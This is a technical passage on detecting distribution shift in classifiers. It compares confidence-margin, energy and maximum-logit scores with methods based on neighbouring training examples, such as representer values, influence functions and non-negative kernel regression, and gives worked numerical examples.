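# Detecting distribution shift from an input's neighbouring training examples, compared with the network's confidence margin

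## What a shift monitor has to decide

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from labelled training examples, and a good test result is only weak evidence of how it will perform on inputs that look nothing like those examples. A shift monitor is a program that runs beside the deployed classifier and raises an alarm when the incoming data have moved away from the training data. The kind that needs the least computation uses the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the class it picks, and assumes that confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs.

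That assumption can fail badly. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to name the surgical instrument visible in video frames of human gallbladder operations at one hospital, then showed it frames of robotic instruments operating on pig kidneys. When the network answered "Grasper", its average confidence was 79.07% on frames like those it was trained on and 94.04% on the robotic frames. A monitor that stops low-confidence predictions would have let the robotic frames pass more readily than the ordinary ones.

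### How the data can change

Write X for an input and Y for its correct label. The training distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each such pair in the training data, and the deployment distribution Q(X, Y) gives the same for the data that arrive in use. Each splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes how often each kind of input turns up. P(Y | X) describes which label is correct for a given input, and it is a probability because some inputs are ambiguous.

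In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the way they are labelled does not, so Q(X) differs from P(X) while Q(Y | X) equals P(Y | X). For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, and the same diseases now appear in grainier pictures. In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes, so Q(Y | X) differs from P(Y | X). Radiologists might, for instance, adopt a stricter rule for calling a faint shadow pneumonia. If the X-rays stay the same, a monitor that uses only inputs cannot detect this change.

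*Label shift* is easier to define by factoring the joint distribution the other way round. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) writes it as Q(X, Y) = Q(Y) · P(X | Y), meaning that the classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. In an epidemic, for example, pneumonia becomes more common but looks the same. If a shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, the probability that a patient with the shadow has pneumonia is 0.25 when 10% of patients have the disease and 0.75 when half of them do. So label shift usually changes both P(X) and P(Y | X). The exception is a task where every input has one certain label. P(Y | X) cannot change in such a task, so label shift is a covariate shift.

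*New classes* are labels missing from the training set, as when a network trained only on cats and dogs is shown an aeroplane. Every answer the network can give is wrong. Many researchers call this semantic shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a change in P(Y), but ordinary label shift also fits that definition. Semantic shift differs from label shift because the training data don't contain the new class at all.

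Mean shift, variance shift and reweighting, in which familiar inputs arrive in new proportions, are all kinds of covariate shift as long as the way inputs are labelled doesn't change. Papers often list mean shift, variance shift and covariate shift as if they were alternatives. A one-dimensional example shows how differently the three kinds behave. Suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Out of 10,000 training examples, about 27 lie more than 3 from the mean, so the training set covers that outer region thinly.

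- Move the mean to 2 (a mean shift), and about 16% of deployment inputs land in the outer region.
- Double the standard deviation (a variance shift), and about 13% do.
- Halve the standard deviation (also a variance shift), and practically none do.
- Make positive values three times as common as negative ones (a reweighting shift), and the share stays at 0.27%, exactly as in training.

The distribution has changed in all four cases, but only the first two put many inputs where training examples are scarce. A contraction is not always harmless, though. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) reports simulations of a detector whose guarantee assumes P(X) = Q(X). Mean shift and larger variance did not raise the share of its alarms that were false. Smaller variance tended to raise that share, but it stayed near the target even when the variance was halved.

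The definition of covariate shift also has a weakness. It requires the labelling, P(Y | X), to stay the same, but Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the training distribution determines P(Y | X) only on its support, roughly the region where inputs have some probability of occurring. Outside that region, we can only assume that the labelling stays the same, and no amount of training data can show whether it does. Their remedy pairs deployment inputs with mostly nearby training inputs and compares the labels within each pair.

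### Three questions that come apart

People who ask for a shift monitor may want any of three things. They may want to know whether this input is unsupported, meaning that it lies where the training set has few or no examples. They may want to know whether the stream of inputs has changed. Or they may want to know whether this prediction is wrong. Take a phone app that sorts pet photographs into cats and dogs, trained on equal numbers of each:

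| What happens | Unsupported input? | Changed stream? | Wrong prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hairless cat, a breed with two training photos, turns up at its usual rate; the app answers "cat" | Yes | No | No |
| A common terrier sits half behind a sofa, as many training dogs do; the app answers "cat" | No | No | Yes |
| Cats rise from 50% to 80% of uploads; the app labels an ordinary cat correctly | No | Yes | No |
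| Users start uploading aeroplanes; the app answers "dog" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cases like the hairless cat are common. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how much of a deployment distribution falls into valid but rarely sampled states. It starts from the Good–Turing estimate, in which the chance that the next input belongs to a state absent from the sample is roughly the number of states seen exactly once, divided by the sample size. If 1,000 examples include 50 such states, about 5% of future inputs will be of a kind the training set lacks, even though a test for shift would correctly find no change. For finely divided data from wearable motion sensors, the paper puts about 95% of the probability in states with fewer than five examples. That figure depends heavily on how finely the states are divided, and the paper's second dataset has only 275 hospital admissions,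 so the 95% is better read as a demonstration than as a typical rate.

A stream has changed when its distribution has changed, and one input is hardly enough to tell. The ordinary cat in the third row is formally an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it comes from a different distribution than the training data, but nothing in the photograph shows this. Rabanser and colleagues compared batches of inputs with statistical tests and stated explicitly that such tests cannot judge any single sample. Their best method detected 19% of simulated shifts from 10 inputs and 79% from 10,000. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives separate scores for windows of images and for single images, on the same move between two collections of remote-sensing pictures. Larger windows generally made the change easier to detect but took longer to fill.

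A real shift may do no damage. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects at rotation angles from 0° to 175° and tested it on angles from 180° to 355°. Their tests detected the shift, but accuracy did not suffer. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Their check for harm classified this shift as benign too. For operators who care only about damage, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) targets only changes that push the model's average error, measured over the stream rather than on a single prediction, too far above its level before deployment.

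For single predictions, an unfamiliar input and a wrong prediction are different things. The best evidence is *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which measures how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch across 27 shifted datasets and two networks. Such a detector rejects every shifted input and accepts every normal one. When the shift was new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of errors, and the errors it missed were all on normal inputs. For covariate shifts it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. One network, for example, still labelled over 80% of images correctly after a brightness change that a strict detector would reject. That network also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, although no input is better supported than a training example.

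Shifts that do cause errors often leave confidence high. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. The networks became 7 to 13 percentage points worse at ranking patients with a condition above patients without it. Their average confidence on wrong predictions was still 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the network and the condition.

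Safety engineers divide the work slightly differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that finds the runway during landing. It treats OOD detection and error detection as complementary monitors and adds a third, which checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions its designers specified, such as weather and position. An image can meet all the specified conditions and still resemble nothing in the training set.

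### What a monitor reads

An inner layer of a neural network, usually the last one before the output, turns the input into a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that represents it. A photograph might become (0.2, 1.7, 0.0), though real vectors have hundreds of entries or more. The final layer turns the feature vector into *logits*, one raw score per class. The *softmax* function then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

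Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which is one source of misplaced confidence. Doubling the logits above to 8, 4 and 2 raises the top probability to 0.98. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks becomes highly confident on almost any input if it is scaled up far enough. A ReLU network, whose units output zero for negative values and pass positive values unchanged, divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function on each. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays within a single region, where the logits are αVx + a for a fixed matrix V and vector a. The gaps between logits then grow linearly with α, and the top probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two rows of V are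 identical.

Inputs need not be extremely far from the training data to produce high confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until confidence reached 99.9%, and the median scaling factor was 8.1. Inputs scaled this way are no longer valid images, but when they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, 99.9% of the noise images still received confidence above 95%. Later designs add safeguards that ordinary networks lack. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a classifier with provably low confidence far from the training data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates the prediction there.

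### How researchers grade a monitor

A monitor for single inputs produces a suspicion score, and two numbers dominate the literature on how good that score is. *AUROC* is the probability that a random shifted input gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal one, with 0.5 as chance. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 3 and two shifted inputs score 2.5 and 4, the shifted input is ahead in five of the six possible pairs, and AUROC is about 0.83. *FPR95* fixes a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs and reports the share of shifted inputs that get through as well. If 40 of 100 shifted inputs pass, FPR95 is 0.40, and lower is better. (The "false positives" here are shifted inputs that the monitor accepts as normal.)

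AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same monitor. When Hein and colleagues showed their ordinary CIFAR-10 network pictures of house numbers, its mean confidence fell from 0.949 to 0.800, and confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.850, which sounds serviceable. But FPR95 was 0.783, so a threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs also accepted more than three quarters of the house numbers. AUROC can also fall below chance. On the robotic surgery frames, the output-based methods that Gutbrod and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of about 0.34, so they mostly rated shifted frames as more normal than normal ones.

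Both numbers usually measure how well a score separates two sources of data, so neither directly measures how many errors a monitor will catch. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on both tasks, separating data sources and catching errors, and the results differed between the two.

### Two families of monitor

Monitors for single inputs differ mainly in the information they use. Some use the network's output, most simply the *margin*, which is the gap between the two highest class scores. Others use the *training neighbourhood*, meaning the stored training examples closest to the input, typically by feature vector, or the examples on which the prediction depends most. *CORE* (2026) describes the contrast between output and feature methods as one of confidence against membership. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticise both kinds of method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer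 the Wrong Questions*. They argue that output scores measure whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to assign, and feature distances measure whether the input's features are far from those in training, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A cat-and-dog classifier needs only the features that tell cats from dogs, so an aeroplane that shares some of them can have a feature vector close to those of dogs and get a confident label. The surgical network behaved much like this. Its feature vectors for the robotic frames clustered mostly near the Grasper class, so a neighbour search in that layer would have found training graspers close by.

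## Scoring an input by the network's confidence margin

A monitor that reads only the network's output needs no stored training data, just the logits that the network produces anyway. Number an input's logits from largest to smallest, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ z_K, where K is the number of classes. Number the softmax probabilities the same way, so that p₁ = exp(z₁) / Σ exp(z_j). Five scores are in common use. Here are their values for one input with logits (5, 1, 0) and another with logits (12, 8, 7):

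| Score | Formula | (5, 1, 0) | (12, 8, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | p₁ | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Margin in logits | z₁ − z₂ | 4 | 4 |
| Margin in probabilities | p₁ − p₂ | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Maximum logit | z₁ | 5 | 12 |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_j) | −5.02 | −12.02 |

Low values are suspicious, except for the energy, where high values are (−5.02 is higher than −12.02).

The maximum softmax probability and both margins are the same for the two inputs because each logit for the second input is 7 higher than the corresponding logit for the first. Adding any constant c to every logit doesn't change the logit margin, since (z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂. It also multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(c), which cancels between the numerator and denominator, so no probability changes. But the maximum logit rises by c, and the energy falls by c. Below, "margin" means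 the margin in logits.

### Closeness to a decision boundary

The final layer computes each logit from the feature vector h as z_k = w_k · h + b_k. The network's answer switches between classes i and j where their logits are equal, and the distance from h to that boundary is (z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖. If i is the top class and j is the runner-up, the margin is this distance multiplied by ‖w_i − w_j‖. A small margin means that the input looks about equally like two known classes, as a handwritten 4 with a closed top looks like a 9. Many ordinary mistakes happen when the margin is small, because a slightly different feature vector would have produced the other answer.

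*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives a formal reason to use such scores. Suppose a monitor may reject a fixed share of correct predictions and should reject as many wrong ones as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule ranks each input by how much more likely it is to occur among correct predictions than among wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, this ratio increases with the probability that the prediction is correct. If p₁ equals that probability for every input (a strict form of calibration), then p₁ is an optimal score. If the classes below the top two also have negligible probability, then p₁ / (1 − p₁) is close to p₁ / p₂, which equals exp(z₁ − z₂), and the margin is optimal too. Distribution shift can easily break the calibration assumption.

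The margin and the top softmax probability can rank inputs differently when several classes share the remaining probability. If input A has logits (3, 1, 1, 1) and input B has logits (3, 1.5, −5, −5), A has the larger margin, 2 against 1.5, but the smaller top probability, 0.71 against 0.82. Multiplying all the logits by 4 changes neither the predicted classes nor the ranking by margin, but A now has the larger top probability too, 0.9990 against 0.9975. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, object to softmax scores because the overall scale of the logits has no effect on accuracy but changes which inputs a monitor rejects. They prove that the ranking by top probability approaches the ranking by margin as the scale grows. They also test a geometric margin, which divides each logit by the length of its w_k before taking the difference between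 the two largest.

Using logits instead of probabilities also avoids a rounding problem. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Once the margin passes about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so inputs with different margins get the same score.

These simple scores have held up well for catching ordinary mistakes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability to find both wrong predictions and OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 80%, so taking the confidence literally would have been misleading. But a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 93% of the time. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under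 Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 20 scores and still found simple probability-based ones strongest for catching mistakes.

Distance from the training data may not add much to confidence here. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined confidence with the distance from an input's feature vector to the class centres, and the combination caught mistakes on familiar data no better than confidence alone. The rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, so distance did contain information that confidence did not, but perhaps mostly noise for this purpose. This distance measure was crude, and a nearest-neighbour distance might do better.

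### The level that a margin discards

Suppose a network has trained on thousands of photographs of each of two nearly identical bird species, and a new photograph of one of them gets logits of (12, 11.8, 0). Its top probability is only 0.55. An unfamiliar object with logits (5, 1, 0) gets 0.976, so a confidence monitor would reject the bird and accept the object. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, pointed out this problem in datasets with many similar classes and proposed scoring inputs by their maximum logit instead, which puts the bird (12) well above the object (5). On Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, using the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easier to tell apart, it made almost no difference.

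The energy is a smooth relative of the maximum logit. With its sign reversed, it always lies between z₁ and z₁ + log K. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show what it can add with two images given to a CIFAR-10 network. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also derive the identity

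log p₁ = energy + z₁.

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and high z₁, so adding the two cancels much of the evidence that an input is familiar.

Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of training inputs, which would make energy a guide to how common an input is. The usual training loss does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding any function c(x) to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged, so two networks can agree on every probability for every input and still have completely different energies. The common level of the logits is a by-product of the architecture and the course of training, though it is often informative. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, using energy cut the average FPR95 from 0.51 to 0.33.

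Whether a monitor should keep the level depends on the decision it is used for. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, split each candidate's score into a part shared by all candidates for that input and a part specific to the candidate. Any comparison of scores whose weights add up to zero cancels the shared part. The margin and the top score minus the average score are both comparisons of this kind.

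Discarding the shared part helped them judge whether the top candidate was correct. With Exomiser, a tool that ranks candidate genes from a patient's symptoms, they used the margin to select the most promising 10% of ultra-rare disease cases. The top candidate was correct in 29.0% of these, compared with 13.3% overall, while the top score alone gave no usable threshold. They then removed relevant documents from a search collection so that some queries had no correct answer. The margin was the worst of three signals at detecting those queries. A classifier faces the same difficulty when an input belongs to a new class.

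### Why the margin grows far from the training data

An input can also have a large margin simply because it lies far out in some direction. This follows from a theorem of Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks, which shows that an input x scaled up by a growing factor α eventually stays within one linear region. Each region consists of the inputs for which the same ReLU units are active, and it is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The ray traced by αx therefore cannot return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one.

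In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is a fixed vector and a_k a fixed number. As α grows, the a_k matter less, and the class with the largest v_k · x has the largest logit. The top probability is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes and each gap is the top logit minus that class's logit. These gaps widen as α grows, so the sum shrinks to zero and the top probability approaches 1.

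For example, suppose the three values of v_k · x are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the constants a_k are 0, 1 and 2, and the ray is already in its last region at α = 1.

| α | Logits | Answer | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1.3, 2.1) | class 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | tie | 0.33 |
| 10 | (5, 4, 3) | class 1 | 0.67 |
| 20 | (10, 7, 4) | class 1 | 0.95 |
| 50 | (25, 16, 7) | class 1 | 0.9999 |

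Here, confidence falls before it rises, and the network's answer changes along the way. The energy also fails to identify distant inputs on this ray. It drops from about −2.6 at α = 1 to −25 at α = 50, which makes the most distant input look the most normal. If all the v_k · x were negative, the energy would eventually rise and could expose the distant input, but the margin would still grow.

The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, including those with average or max pooling. It requires that no two classes have the same v_k, a condition on the weights that Hein and colleagues consider very weak for a normally trained network. It holds for almost every x, and the exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest v_k · x. It also requires an unbounded input space, so it does not directly apply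 to valid images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, though, the same scaling produced valid images that the network classified with too much confidence. The theorem also does not cover an unusual input at an ordinary distance, such as a frame of robotic surgery.

Many current networks fall outside the theorem because they use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer to a fixed spread and so largely cancels any increase in the input's size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that, in infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number, a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input lies from the training data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. They also showed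 that some networks with layer normalisation minimise the training loss and still have unbounded outputs, so the guarantee depends partly on the training process.

A bounded output can still be very confident. With two classes, a margin of 10 gives a top probability of 0.99995. Layer normalisation may therefore stop confidence from rising along a ray without ever lowering it.

### Temperature, outliers and distance

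The simplest remedy for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Engineers choose T on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy. With T = 2, the logits (5, 1, 0) give a top probability of 0.82 instead of 0.976. Temperature scaling can correct average overconfidence on data like the held-out set, but it doesn't change the predicted classes or the ranking of inputs by margin. A margin monitor therefore raises the same alarms if its threshold is adjusted to match. The theorem also still applies, because a gap that grows in proportion to α still does so after division by T.

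Temperature can change how inputs rank by top probability. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes the success of ODIN, an earlier detector, to a temperature that moves the softmax score back towards the logits. At very high T, the top probability is approximately 1/K + (z₁ − z̄)/(KT), where K is the number of classes, z₁ is the largest logit and z̄ is the average logit, so the ranking follows z₁ − z̄. Adding the same constant to every logit still leaves this difference unchanged.

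Recent tests confirm that a temperature fitted on normal data does little once the data shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested geospatial classifiers on images with added cloud. In one case, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that methods that adjust confidence after training helped on familiar data and under mild corruption, but under severe shift they could make calibration worse than no adjustment. A newer variant, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), sets the temperature by an input's confidence rank. It assumes that a shift changes confidence values but roughly preserves their order, so it is unlikely to help with shifted inputs that already rank above normal ones.

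Another response is to train the network on outliers. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised confidence on them. For CIFAR-10, mean confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and test error did not rise. But when they searched near the noise images for versions that raised confidence, the mean rose to 0.985. Training on the highest-confidence version they could find near each noise image reduced that figure to 0.112.

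The benefit depended on the images. This stricter training lowered mean confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but on the photographs of CIFAR-100, which look much more like those of CIFAR-10, mean confidence stayed at 0.764. The theorem still applied, so scaling up random noise could still raise confidence to 99.9%, but the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

Liu and colleagues trained the network to give high energy to outliers, taken from a large collection of unrelated photographs, and low energy to its normal training images. This loss constrains the common level of the logits, and average FPR95 fell from 0.33 to 0.03. In the published benchmark results gathered in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025), the best outlier-trained methods beat the best scores that need no retraining in some settings but not in others. With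 CIFAR-100 as the training data, outlier training did better on new classes similar to the known ones, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.811. With a 200-class version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it did worse on more distant inputs, with 0.890 against 0.939.

The remaining reply changes the output layer so that confidence depends on distance. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) calls an uncertainty estimate distance-aware if it rises steadily with the distance to the training data, which the paper measures to the nearest training point. Hein and colleagues proved that a classical design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, loses its confidence far from the data. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. Far from all of them, every term is close to zero, the logits are nearly equal, and each class gets a probability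 near 1/K. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With γ = 1, ten classes, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.2 is enough.

In practice, such a layer usually sits on top of an ordinary network and measures distance between feature vectors, so the guarantee no longer covers the input itself. The network can still give confident answers on inputs like the robotic surgery frames, whose feature vectors lay close to familiar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* tested a Gaussian-process output layer, which is also distance-based, and found that it roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy but did not fully restore calibration.

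*Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* compares RBF layers with ordinary ones on the same features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network. For new classes similar to those of ImageNet, AUROC was 0.788 with the RBF layers and 0.678 with the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary output layer. It was higher still, at 0.838, with a distance to the class centres computed directly from the features and adjusted for their overall spread. Much of the benefit of distance is therefore available without changing the classifier.

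## Finding the training examples an input relies on

A search for the training examples behind a prediction can return quite different lists depending on whether it looks for examples that are close to the input, examples that contribute a large part of the network's score, or examples whose removal from the training set would change the prediction. Each criterion has its own formula, and the three can disagree even in very small cases.

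### Distance, contribution and influence

The new input has feature vector h, and training example i has feature vector h_i. The simplest measure is the distance ‖h − h_i‖, which does not account for the example's label or its effect on training.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split each logit into one contribution per training example, which they call a representer value. Their theorem applies when the training loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared final-layer weights, with λ > 0, and the gradient with respect to those weights has reached zero. The logit of class j is then

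z_j = Σ_i α_ij (h_i · h), with α_ij = −(1 / 2λn) · ∂L_i/∂z_j,

where n is the number of training examples and L_i is the loss on example i. The proof is short. At zero gradient, the pull of the penalty on the weights balances the combined pull of the examples. The weights are therefore themselves a weighted sum of training feature vectors, and multiplying them by h gives the formula.

With the usual cross-entropy loss, −∂L_i/∂z_j equals 1 − p_ij if j is the correct class of example i, and −p_ij otherwise, where p_ij is the probability the network gives class j for that example. An example therefore counts for its own class and against the others, most strongly when the network still fits it poorly. Subtracting the runner-up's formula from the top class's splits the margin into contributions from the training examples, so a monitor can trace a large margin to the examples that produce it.

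Such a list can explain a mistake. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on animal photographs, and it misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest contributions against "antelope". Those four images contained antelopes but were labelled as other animals in the picture, such as zebras or elephants.

A training example can make a large contribution without being close to the input, because h_i · h is an inner product. Doubling h doubles every contribution, so an input far from the training data can have large contributions from many examples, just as it can have a large margin.

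Influence measures how the prediction would change if an example had been absent from training. Retraining without each example in turn would answer this exactly, at enormous cost. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approximate the answer with a tool from robust statistics. Removing example i changes the loss on a test input t by about

(1/n) ∇L_t · H⁻¹ ∇L_i,

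where the gradients run over all the network's parameters and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that the example was helpful. The inverse Hessian gives more influence to an example that pulls the parameters in a direction where the other examples offer little resistance.

A deployed monitor doesn't have the correct label, so it can't compute L_t. It can use the gradient of the predicted class's logit, or of the margin, instead of ∇L_t.

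A toy example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a network computes a score for "cat" from two features. Its training set contains 99 ordinary cats with feature vector (1, 0) and one hairless cat with (0, 1), all with a target score of 1. Training minimises half the sum of the squared errors plus half the sum of the squared weights, which gives weights of 0.99 and 0.5. A new cat with feature vector (1, 0.3) then scores 0.99 + 0.15 = 1.14.

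| | One ordinary cat | The hairless cat |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the new cat | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Change in score after removing it and retraining | −0.0001 | −0.15 |
| The same change, estimated with the inverse Hessian | −0.0001 | −0.075 |

The ordinary cats are nearest, but removing one of them makes almost no difference because the other 98 keep the first weight almost unchanged. The hairless cat is four times as far away, but it is the only example that affects the second weight. The Hessian estimate of its influence is half the true value because the estimate assumes a small change, and removing this example halves the curvature of the loss in its direction.

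Koh and Liang found a related effect with real data. In a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, many training 7s lowered the model's confidence that a test 7 was a 7. A measure of pixel similarity would have counted all those 7s as helpful.

### What the measures cost and how far to trust them

Finding the nearest examples by brute force takes one distance calculation per stored example. Computing contributions takes one inner product per example, after refitting the final layer once to bring its gradient close to zero.

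Influence takes much more computation. For a network with p parameters and n training examples, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. With ten million parameters, the matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries and fill about 400 terabytes. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the product H⁻¹∇L_t step by step, where each step takes about as much computation as a gradient. They then take one inner product per training example.

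*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews later versions. Most deep networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so their Hessian may have no usable inverse. A common substitute is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian and never has negative eigenvalues, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it invertible. To apply the inverse, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for each test input, while EK-FAC does most of its computation in advance by breaking each layer's part of the matrix into two much smaller matrices.

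Yeh and colleagues compared how long contributions and influence take to compute on CIFAR-10. Scoring all training images for one test image took 0.10 seconds with contributions, after a one-off refit of about 7 seconds, and 267 seconds with influence. Faster approximations have since narrowed that gap. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that contributions also have a drawback, because they depend only on the last layer's features, whereas influence takes in the whole network.

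In the same experiments, the influence of every training example was exactly zero for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. When a network is very confident of the label used to compute the loss, the loss is almost flat and its gradient vanishes. This is a serious problem for monitoring, because confident predictions are the ones that a shift monitor most needs to check. Replacing the loss with the margin should stop the test image's gradient from vanishing, but training examples that the network already fits almost perfectly would still have almost no influence.

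Koh and Liang checked their estimates by retraining. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely across the 500 most influential examples. Zhu and Cangelosi cite several studies in which such estimates for deep networks did not match the results of retraining.

Randomness in training accounts for part of the disagreement. Retraining on identical data gives a different network, so Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence as a change in the distribution of outcomes over many training runs. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on this distribution barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. An example can therefore support a prediction by keeping it stable, which the usual influence score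 does not detect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions approximate a usually more accurate method that follows an example's effect through every step of training but needs more computation. Unlike the classical derivation, their proof does not require the loss to be convex.

Adding up the influences of individual training examples can give a very inaccurate estimate of a whole neighbourhood's influence. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that removing a group can move the parameters too far for the first-order approximation to hold. In the toy case, the estimated influences of the 99 ordinary cats add up to about 0.01, but removing all of them lowers the score by 0.99. Basu and colleagues added second-order terms, which brought the estimates for linear models closer to the results of retraining.

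### Dropping redundant neighbours

The k nearest examples may contain many near-copies of one another. If 40 of 50 neighbours are frames from the same video, those 40 give little more information than one frame would. *Non-negative kernel regression* (NNK) approximates the input by combining its neighbours, and keeps only those that improve the approximation.

Shekkizhar and Ortega (2020), in *DeepNNK*, apply it to a network's feature vectors. They measure the similarity K of two vectors as half of one plus their cosine, so that it runs from 0 to 1. Starting from the k nearest examples, they choose weights w_i ≥ 0 that minimise

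1 − 2 Σ_i w_i K(x, x_i) + Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j K(x_i, x_j).

The whole expression is the squared error in rebuilding the input x from its neighbours. The second term rewards similarity to x, and the third penalises similarity among the neighbours. Because no weight can be negative, the best weight for a redundant neighbour is usually zero.

For two candidates A and B, both survive only if

K(A, B) < K(x, B) / K(x, A) < 1 / K(A, B).

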